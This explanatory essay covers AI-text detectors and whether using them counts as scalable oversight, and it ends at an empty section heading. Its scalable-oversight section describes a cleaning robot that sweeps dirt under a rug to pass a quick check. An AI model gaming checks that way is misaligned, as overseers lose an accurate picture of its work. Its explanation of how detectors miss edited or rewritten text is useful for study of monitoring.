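# Using AI to detect AI-written text, and whether that counts as scalable oversight

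## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made one available to anyone with a browser. AI-text detection is the attempt to tell whether a language model or a person wrote a text. Some readers do this by eye, but institutions mostly use a *detector*, a program that estimates whether a language model produced a text and is usually a machine-learning model itself.

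The demand comes from people whose job is to read submissions. Journals that use the manuscript system ScholarOne received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the smallest journals received 81% more, as ScholarOne's general manager, Josh Dahl, reported in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026). Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. These "desk rejections" grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all editorial decisions grew 43%. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, according to *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where the journal's editor-in-chief teaches. *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that some editors in applied linguistics and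 writing studies say their submissions doubled or tripled within a year. It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to AI. Dahl points out that either low-effort machine-written papers or an ordinary expansion of research would produce the pattern in the ScholarOne figures.

The proposal is to run every text through a detector that returns a score, and have people look closely at the texts with high scores. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*, describes the same process and explains why institutions want a machine involved. People who are good at spotting AI text are scarce, and one person's judgment varies from text to text, although heavy users of AI writing tools can be very good at it and a panel of human judges can even beat automated tools in a controlled setting. Automated checking is also cheap. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues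 (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, put the price of checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words each at $376 with the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model that they simply asked for a verdict. Versions of the scheme are already running. The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score too high, and the EA Forum has labeled them since July 2026.

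### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each text a number, called its *score*. Somebody has to choose a *threshold*, and any text that scores above it is flagged as AI-written. Suppose an editor runs a detector over 100 manuscripts and later learns for certain who wrote each one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
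| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of AI-written texts it fails to flag, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The *sensitivity* is one minus the false negative rate, here 90%. The *base rate* is the share of all the texts that are AI-written, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The *precision* is the share of flagged texts that are AI-written, here 18 of 22, or about 82%.

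The false positive rate is the share of human texts that get flagged, and it is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. An editor who hears "5% false positives" may conclude that 95 of every 100 flagged authors used AI. In the table, 4 of the 22 flags are mistakes, which is 18%. The false positive rate is lower because it divides those four mistakes by all the human texts, so it is of little use to an author under suspicion.

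Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but lets more AI text through. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table holds 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one AI text and one human text. In 18 × 76 = 1,368 of them, the detector flagged the AI text and passed the human one, so the AI text must have scored higher. In 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, the human text scored higher. In the remaining 224 pairs, both texts fall on the same side of the threshold and the table doesn't show which scored higher, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.855 to 0.995. The AUROC describes how well the detector ranks texts overall, but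 the editor has to deal with the errors at one threshold.

### Why it looks like scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for a problem that seems similar to the editor's. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for the problem of keeping an AI system's behaviour good when people have the resources to check only a little of it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and wanted methods that keep working once models pass human level. Scalable oversight therefore covers methods for reliably supervising AI systems when their work is too much or too difficult for people to check directly.

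Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problem with a robot that cleans offices. The real standard for its work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. That takes too long to do for every training run, so trainers rely on quick checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These checks "don't perfectly track what we care about", and a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass. One remedy they suggested was to combine a few thorough inspections with many quick checks.

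The detector scheme has the same structure. The score corresponds to the dirt check, an editor's careful reading to the expensive inspection, and whichever language model may have written the manuscript to the system under supervision. Since the detector is usually a model too, this looks like one AI supervising another in practice, with a person stepping in where it matters. The volume of text makes the comparison more urgent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. The paper is about code in AI laboratories, and it quotes an OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have a second copy of a model read what the first produced.

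The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the need for scalable oversight to two practical difficulties: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some work is too complex for people to evaluate well. A detector helps only with the first, which leaves a gap in the comparison. Knowing that a machine probably wrote a proof does not help an editor who cannot follow it. The techniques that Bowman and colleagues list are mostly aimed at the second difficulty. In *debate*, for instance, a model argues both sides of a question so that a human judge can reach an answer they could not have reached alone.

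### OpenAI's classifier of 2023

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI became one of the first companies to offer the public a detector after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the tool. The company was concerned about automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty and chatbots posing as people. Jan Leike, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier helped to develop recursive reward modelling, another of the techniques on Bowman and colleagues' list, so the two lines of work have been connected from the start.

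To build the classifier, OpenAI collected texts that it believed people had written and split each into a prompt and a response. It then had its own and other organisations' language models answer the same prompts. This produced pairs of human and AI text on the same topic, and OpenAI trained another language model to tell the two apart. For the public version, OpenAI set a very high confidence threshold for labelling a text "likely AI-written".

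The results were poor all the same. On what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. Apply those rates to the editor's 100 manuscripts and the classifier flags about 5 of the 20 AI texts and about 7 of the 80 human ones. A reviewer working through the flagged pile would have met more innocent authors than guilty ones. (The name "challenge set" suggests harder texts than usual, so everyday performance may have been somewhat better.)

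OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did significantly worse in languages other than English, and could be defeated by editing. It was also sometimes extremely confident and wrong on writing very unlike its training data, so treating a high score as strong evidence was risky. OpenAI told users not to make it a "primary decision-making tool". On 20 July 2023, less than six months after the release, the company withdrew it, citing its low rate of accuracy.

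The best detectors of 2025 and 2026 do far better. In tests by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, both Pangram 4.1 and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

### Six assumptions

With numbers like those, the old complaint that detectors simply do not work has lost most of its force. But they are numbers about particular collections of text, and an editor needs more than a good test result before acting on a score. The scheme as a whole depends on six assumptions:

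1. Text from language models differs measurably from text by people.
2. The difference carries over to writers and models that the detector's developers had no samples from.
3. Whoever sets the threshold knows the false positive and false negative rates for the kind of text at hand.
4. They also know the base rate, at least roughly.
5. The people who review flagged texts can correct the detector's mistakes.
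6. What the detector detects is what its user cares about.

For some texts, there can be no measurable difference between human and AI versions. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. Ordinary prose leaves far more room for choice, and the test results of 2026 show a difference for the models and writers tested, but not whether it will persist. Tewari thinks detectors inevitably lag behind the models they are meant to identify, because each new model makes the training data a little more out of date.

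Error rates have the same weakness. Jessica Hullman defends Pangram's record in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, but notes that a target false positive rate holds only while the calibration texts resemble the texts the detector is used on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to give 1% false positives on benchmark human text, then tested them on web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models. The detectors flagged more than 1% of those pages, although a little early machine text among them may account for part of the excess.

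Text written before ChatGPT can be used to measure a detector's false positive rate. The false negative rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a set of real submissions whose authors are known to have used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays from before ChatGPT to confirm that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely label human work "AI". It could not meaningfully estimate how much the detectors missed in later essays, because the researchers had no way of knowing who had used AI.

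The base rate, meaning how common AI writing is, tends to be estimated with a detector as well. The editors of *Organization Science* ran Pangram over 6,957 submissions to find out how much AI writing they were receiving. They had two years of submissions from before ChatGPT for comparison, which is a safeguard against false positives. A new journal or course has no such archive, so its base rate would come from the same detector whose flags the base rate is supposed to help interpret.

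The scheme was proposed because human reviewers are short of time, but those reviewers may be using AI themselves. WashU reports that more than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* involved some AI use. Hullman describes a similar pattern at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that drew more than 60,000 abstracts for its 2027 meeting, where about half of the reviews of Hullman's own papers scored over 50% on Pangram. Those reviewers were judging papers, not a detector's flags, but a reviewer who gives flagged text to a chatbot adds a second machine opinion where the scheme requires a human one.

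The last assumption would remain in doubt even if detectors never erred. A detector such as Pangram estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the words, while a teacher wants to know whether a student understands the material, and an editor wants to know whether a paper is any good. The wording is evidence about these things, and sometimes good evidence. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI gives articles a sheen while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". An editor who sees a lot of such papers might reasonably treat AI prose as a warning sign. But Desai and colleagues separate the origin of a text's prose from the origin of its ideas, and either can come from AI without the other. If a researcher with a sound result has a model rewrite the paper in better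 English, a detector that works perfectly may flag it. The same detector won't flag an essay that a student wrote in their own words after taking the whole argument from a chatbot.

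## How a detector turns a text into a score

Detectors score a text in one of three ways. Some calculate how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. The rest give the text to a general-purpose language model and ask whether AI wrote it. Each type makes mistakes on different texts, so a high score from one may deserve much more trust than a high score from another.

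### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model handles text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it writes by picking from the likely ones. To score an existing text, the detector runs the text through a model and looks up the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it.

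Take the sentence "She put the kettle on and made some tea". Suppose a model has processed the first four words and gives the next five these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

| Word | on | and | made | some | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The product of the five numbers is 0.016. Products shrink as texts get longer, so detectors instead take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and drop the minus sign. That gives the *log-perplexity*, here 0.83. The *perplexity* is e raised to that power, here about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely words. If she had made some soup instead, and the model gave "soup" a probability of 0.005, the perplexity would rise to about 5.7.

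Language models mostly produce text that other language models can easily predict, so low perplexity suggests that a text is AI-written, but it is a weak signal on its own. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) had several models continue the openings of news articles, then compared the continuations with the original articles. Ranking the texts by average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.86 for the small model GPT-2 and only 0.77 for the much larger GPT-NeoX. According to Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, the first version of the commercial detector GPTZero combined perplexity with a second measurement, "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies along the text.

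Mitchell and colleagues' DetectGPT extracts more information from the same probabilities by comparing a text with altered copies of itself. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023), Mitchell explained that language models have small, arbitrary biases towards one phrasing over another, so almost any rewording of a model's own text makes it less probable to that model. Rewording a person's text is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

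To test a passage, DetectGPT makes 100 altered copies, each time blanking out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone and using a second model, T5, to fill the gaps. The language model suspected of writing the passage then scores the original and all the copies, and DetectGPT subtracts the copies' average log-probability from the original's. It also divides the difference by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities, which helps a little. A large positive result means that the original is at a local peak of probability, where small changes tend to make the text less probable, and DetectGPT flags the passage. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, this raised the AUROC to 0.95, from 0.81 for the best earlier method of the same kind.

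The method's main weakness is that it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text. In practice nobody knows which model that is, and ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available anyway. When Mitchell and colleagues used a different model as a stand-in, detection got worse. Scoring 100 rewritten copies of every passage is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) dropped the rewritten copies and instead compared each token with the alternatives a model might have put in its place.

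### Correcting for unusual topics

Perplexity has a deeper problem, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the capybara problem. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is fairly predictable given the request, but a detector is given only the answer, and in most contexts "capybara" is very unlikely to appear near "black holes". The passage therefore had a high perplexity, and a perplexity detector would have classified it as human-written. DetectGPT also misclassified it.

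Their own detector, Binoculars, asks how surprising the words are compared with how surprising any machine's words would be at the same points in the text. It needs two closely related models. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with extra training in following instructions. Write p for the probabilities from Falcon-7B and q for those from Falcon-7B-Instruct. For a text of L tokens, with xᵢ as the token at position i and v running over the whole vocabulary:

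log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The first line is the usual measure of how surprising the actual words are to the second model. The second line is how surprising the next word would be to that model, on average, if the first model had chosen it given the same preceding text. When a story has a capybara peering through a telescope, the next word is hard to predict whether a person or a model is writing. An unusual topic therefore raises both quantities, and dividing one by the other cancels much of this effect, leaving the writer's own tendency to pick words that a model would not.

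Human texts average a Binoculars score of about 1, and AI texts score lower. (Programs that expect AI texts to score higher reverse the sign.) Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901, below which a text is classed as AI. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for either kind of text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73. If the same Falcon model produced both figures, the expected surprise was about 3.0, so the wording was surprising, but less so than expected for the subject.

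Without any training on ChatGPT's output, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT texts in collections of news, stories and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues suspect that it transfers so well because modern models have similar designs and were trained on much the same web pages. Researchers still compare new detectors with it. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on one such detector, runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, each with the Falcon pair and with two pairs of newer models.

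The mistakes Binoculars makes are fairly easy to explain. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the AI range, because it appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict it almost word for word. Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, further into the human range than human writing does, because no language model would produce them. In languages that are rare on the web, Binoculars seldom flags human writing but misses a lot of AI text, probably because the Falcon models are poor at those languages. Hans and colleagues describe the score as a measure of whether a similar language model could have generated the text, and a model could have generated the Constitution even though people wrote it.

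### Training a classifier on pairs

A developer can also train a neural network to find the differences without a theory of what they are. This takes many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and it is hard to keep the network from learning the wrong differences. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the AI examples are essays on climate change, the network can label them all correctly by topic alone. OpenAI avoided this in its 2023 classifier by pairing human and AI answers to the same prompt. Emi and Spero, who built Pangram's detector, took the pairing further.

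The detector's developers started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human text that they used in training, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of the same length. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the number of stars and the word count. For a student essay, they first asked a model to suggest a title and then asked for an essay with that title and length. Sometimes the model had to continue from the document's opening sentences, which brings its style closer to the original and makes the pair harder to tell apart. They also removed giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network would otherwise learn to detect those and little else.

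More pairs of this sort stopped helping after about 40,000 examples for each kind of text. Emi and Spero put this down to most examples being too easy: the network soon gets nearly all of them right and has nothing left to learn from. So they went looking for human texts that it got wrong, which machine-learning researchers call "hard negatives". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on an ordinary sample of human texts and their mirrors.
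2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Have a language model write a mirror of each wrongly flagged text, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a stiff encyclopedia article. If only that article were added to the training data, the classifier might learn that stiff articles on that subject are human. The third step also adds the article's mirror, an AI version of the same article, so the classifier has to find a finer difference. On about 4 million human documents that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles, it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are the company's own figures, but outside tests have also found a low false positive rate.

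### Scoring degrees of AI editing

The labels "human" and "AI" poorly describe much of what people now write. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked for changes to the user's own text. In the paper's own test, Pangram's classifier at the time nearly always gave human texts polished by a model a score close to 0 or 1, however light or heavy the polishing.

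A detector can look for the boundary between a paragraph written by a person and one written by a model. There is no such boundary when a model rephrases a person's paragraph, because every sentence expresses the person's idea in the model's words. EditLens, a detector from the same company, therefore scores the whole text from 0 to 1 based on how much AI has changed it.

To train it, the developers took texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release and had language models edit them, using instructions from a list of 303 that ranged from fixing mistakes to heavy rewriting. They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of their measures turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the distance between the two texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (a standard measure of how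 closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction). Three people who read a lot of AI text also judged which of two edited versions had more AI editing, and their choices agreed moderately well with the distances. The developers then trained a language model to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since an editor or a teacher won't have the original.

EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. On the same test, Pangram's older classifier reached 73.0% and Binoculars 48.5%, though neither was built to give a three-way answer. The EditLens score seems to respond to AI editing specifically, rather than to editing in general. AI editing raised the score of human text by 0.38 on average but barely changed the score of text that was already AI-written, and edits by human experts usually lowered the score of AI text. Of nine standard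 commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

Anyone can see some of what EditLens can pick up. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared AI-edited texts with human writing and found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in the edited texts, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. The same paper divides the scores of one version of EditLens into three zones: human below 0.16, edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above 0.63.

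A single score doesn't show what kind of editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026), which scores texts word by word, treats the total amount of AI editing as the product of its scope and its intensity. Its totals correlate with EditLens's scores at 0.91 and 0.94. But rewriting a fifth of an essay at an intensity of 0.9 gives the same total, 0.18, as lightly retouching nine-tenths of it at 0.2, even though a teacher might forgive only the retouching.

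### Where trained classifiers fail

A trained classifier depends on its training examples, and early classifiers failed badly on text unlike those examples. Mitchell and colleagues found that detectors OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output did about as well as DetectGPT on English news, much worse on medical text, and failed altogether on German. Emi and Spero reported far better results for Pangram in 2024. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught at least 99.6% of texts from each of seven models whose output was not in its training data. EditLens lost some accuracy on text from a model it had not been trained on, and less on email, a kind of text that was also new to it.

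More recent evidence is less favorable. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers and 400 AI-rewritten abstracts from each of several language models. Pangram labelled one of the human abstracts "fully AI-generated" and the rest "fully human-written". But it also labelled many of the rewrites "fully human-written", even though it had a middle label for AI-assisted text. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer.

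Rewritten abstracts are harder to catch than fully generated ones, which partly explains why these results are so much worse than the 97% that Desai and colleagues found for Pangram 4.1. It doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, since both were rewriting abstracts. Detection depends heavily on which model was used, and an editor usually doesn't know that.

### Asking a language model

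The simplest detector is a general-purpose language model that is asked whether a text is AI-written. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, prompts a model to decide whether a post is primarily human-written or AI-generated, considering only the text. The model's one-word answer gives a verdict but doesn't show how close the decision was, so the program divides the probability the model gives to "AI" by the sum of the probabilities it gives to "AI" and "HUMAN". For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "AI" and 0.2 for "HUMAN" give a score of 0.75.

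Prompting a language model to judge whether a text is AI-written takes no training, and the strongest models are now very good at it. Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, matched Pangram in the tests by Desai and colleagues. However, nobody built these models to detect AI text or tuned them to avoid false accusations, and weaker ones can do very badly. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that the small model GPT-5 Nano flagged 46.7% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written, though they were written years before ChatGPT was released.

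A teacher with a suspicious essay may ask a chatbot a narrower question, whether it wrote the essay itself. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly can't answer this correctly. In the study, ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Each model then answered yes or no to whether it had written each of the texts. Only a tenth of the texts were its own, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and no model beat that. The average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should offer more clues.

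In a second test, the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Up to 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Where the models' written reasoning was available, it often linked good writing with GPT and Claude. GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released yet. Most of the models could name their own family when asked directly, so the failure isn't explained by their not knowing what they are. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

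Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own writing. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) traced much of this disagreement to differences in how the tests were set up. They varied the kind of text, whether a model saw one text or two, and whether the text appeared as something the user had pasted in or as the model's own earlier reply. Models generally did better when they had to choose between two texts. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a weaker model, but they did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one, because they picked the stronger model's text as their own.

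St. Amand and colleagues then used almost the same prompts to ask the models which of the two texts was better. The answers closely tracked the answers about authorship: depending on the kind of text, one accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. A model's answers about authorship therefore seem to largely reflect which text it rates as better. Models do also seem to have some ability to recognize their own writing. In the researchers' statistical fit, most models were still right more than half the time against a rival of equal strength, but the test that compared only closely matched models had too few samples to be conclusive.

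Neither study included human texts, so neither shows how often a chatbot would claim a student's essay as its own. Still, a tendency to claim any well-written text would hurt the best writers in the class. It may also matter when models judge each other's work, since a model that mistakes good text for its own may be hard to distinguish from one that favours its own text.

### What the score measures

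All three designs work only from the finished wording, with no record of whether a person typed it or a model generated it. An experiment in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that matters. To build a chatbot, companies first train a *base model* to continue any sort of text, then give it further training, called *post-training*, to turn it into a helpful assistant. Anand and colleagues gave both versions of several models the same human-written openings from news articles, college essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept the continuations to similar lengths and discarded base-model text that had become nonsense.

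Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by the post-trained models and only 9.2% of those by the base models. For GPTZero the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. Models wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors were mostly responding to the polished style that post-training produces. The low rates for base models matter less to an editor, because hardly anyone writes a paper with one. But a detector's "AI-written" label means "written the way AI assistants usually write", so it can be wrongly applied to a person who writes that way, and a detector can miss text from a model that was made to write differently.

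A chatbot's essay would get the same score if a student copied it out by hand or happened to write the same sentences alone.

With watermarking, the company that runs a language model makes it favour certain secretly chosen tokens, and a program that has the list checks whether they appear more often than expected by chance. This only helps detect text from models whose makers added a watermark. Ordinary detectors rely instead on patterns that models produce unintentionally. Mitchell and colleagues remark that models that imitate human writing imperfectly "essentially watermark themselves implicitly".

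A model can sometimes use more than the wording to judge whether it wrote something earlier in the same conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also planted a representation of "bread" in the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended partly on that earlier activity, which is much closer to evidence about the act of writing than the wording is. The ability was unreliable even in the best models Lindsey tested, and it can't help with an essay pasted into a new chat, because the model has no internal activity from when the essay was written.

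## Whether machine text stays distinguishable from human text

The unintended patterns that detectors rely on could fade as language models improve, leaving nothing to detect. In 2023, two groups of researchers used the same mathematics to assess how serious this threat is and reached conclusions that seem opposed.

### A ceiling on every detector

A person writing 500 words has some probability, usually minuscule, of producing any particular 500-word text. A language model has its own probability of producing the same text. The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are. For any group of texts, we can compare the model's probability of writing one of them with the person's. TV is the largest difference across all possible groups. It is 0 if the model and the person have identical probabilities for every text, and 1 if no text could come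 from both.

The real list is far too long to work with, so suppose that only four texts are possible:

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person writes it | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the model writes it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The gap is largest for C and D together. The model writes one of these with probability 0.7 and the person with probability 0.3, so the TV is 0.4. A detector that flags C and D has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, and no other rule gives a wider gap between the two rates. More computing power wouldn't help, because text C is the same string of words whoever wrote it. In general, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV. Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that if half the texts are AI-written, even a detector that knows every probability exactly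 will be wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, which is 30% here.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a ceiling on the AUROC from this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. At a false positive rate of x, the sensitivity can be at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The highest possible curve therefore starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The region above it is a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV. The area under the curve is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which expands to the formula above.

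| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the most relevant one for an editor. At the distance where AUROC can be as high as 0.875, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human authors will still miss at least 49% of the AI-written papers. Real detectors may not reach this upper limit on AUROC. In the four-text example, the formula allows an AUROC of 0.82, but the best detector achieves 0.75 (counting ties as half).

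The theorem holds for any two probability distributions. The human text could come from one person or a whole population, and the model could be general or trained to mimic a particular group. To predict that detection will fail, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that more advanced models write more like humans, which shrinks the TV. They considered this assumption intuitive but acknowledged that it is very hard to analyze, because nobody can reliably estimate the TV of real writing from a limited sample of texts.

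A lower bound on the TV is easier to find. The TV is never smaller than the gap between a detector's sensitivity and its false positive rate, so any successful detector provides a useful bound. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 had a sensitivity of 97% and no false positives, so the TV between the human and AI texts in those tests must be about 0.97 or more, sampling error aside. A poor result is much less informative, because the two kinds of writing may overlap or the detector may just be bad.

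### More text raises the ceiling

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month after Sadasivan and colleagues' paper. It replied that this pessimism comes from giving the detector a single, fixed piece of text, and that the distance between human and machine text grows when the detector has more text.

For example, if 55% of AI-written sentences contain some small habit of style, against 45% of human sentences, the TV for a single sentence is 0.1 and the best possible guess is right 55% of the time. For a passage of 25 sentences, guessing that it is AI-written if at least 13 of them show the habit is right about 69% of the time. The same majority rule is right about 84% of the time with 101 sentences and about 98% with 401. At 401 sentences the TV is roughly 0.96, up from 0.1 for a single sentence.

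Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If the TV for one sample is δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A)), so halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed. Detection is impossible only if δ is exactly 0. Their main example is a social media account that may be a bot, where an investigator can easily collect many posts.

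Sentences in one essay are not independent, because they share a topic and a tone. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to such text and found that detection takes more samples when each sentence depends heavily on the ones before it. In an extreme case, a writer might show the habit in every sentence of an essay or in none, so 401 sentences would be no more informative than one. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that concluding its errors shrink to zero requires added assumptions about how human and machine writing differ.

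The experimental support is suggestive but old. Chakraborty and colleagues compared 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages with matching texts by GPT-2. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for a detector that uses single words to 0.97 for one that uses runs of six words. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because few six-word runs occur twice in such a small collection, so even two samples from the same writer would look different by this measure. A simple classifier they trained provides more direct evidence. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two passages from the same source.

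The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues held the amount of text fixed and asked what happens as models get closer to human writing, while Chakraborty and colleagues held the difference between human and machine text fixed and asked what happens as the text gets longer. If models do get closer, a detector needs more text to reach the same accuracy, which only some users can supply. A forum's moderators can look at two years of a member's posts, but an editor has one manuscript. A teacher could pool a student's essays from a whole term, but that only works if the same source wrote all of them. If a student used a chatbot for one essay in ten, testing the pooled essays would probably miss it.

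Both results also describe the best possible detector, which knows how likely a human and a machine each are to produce any given text. Real detectors have to learn the difference from examples, and that difference varies. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft don't share one set of probabilities. Machine text varies too. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) list model size, language, document length and the amount of human involvement among the factors that affect how detectable a text is. Another is how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Always taking the most likely word makes text repetitive, while sampling from the whole vocabulary lets in some bad choices, so most programs sample only from the more likely words.

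A detector for general use has to work for all these pairings at once. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this to universities. It concludes that a detector given only one finished text must trade off false accusations against missed cases wherever the writing of a varied student body overlaps with AI output. That is true, but how much it matters depends on the size of the overlap, which the theory can't determine.

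### The style that post-training leaves

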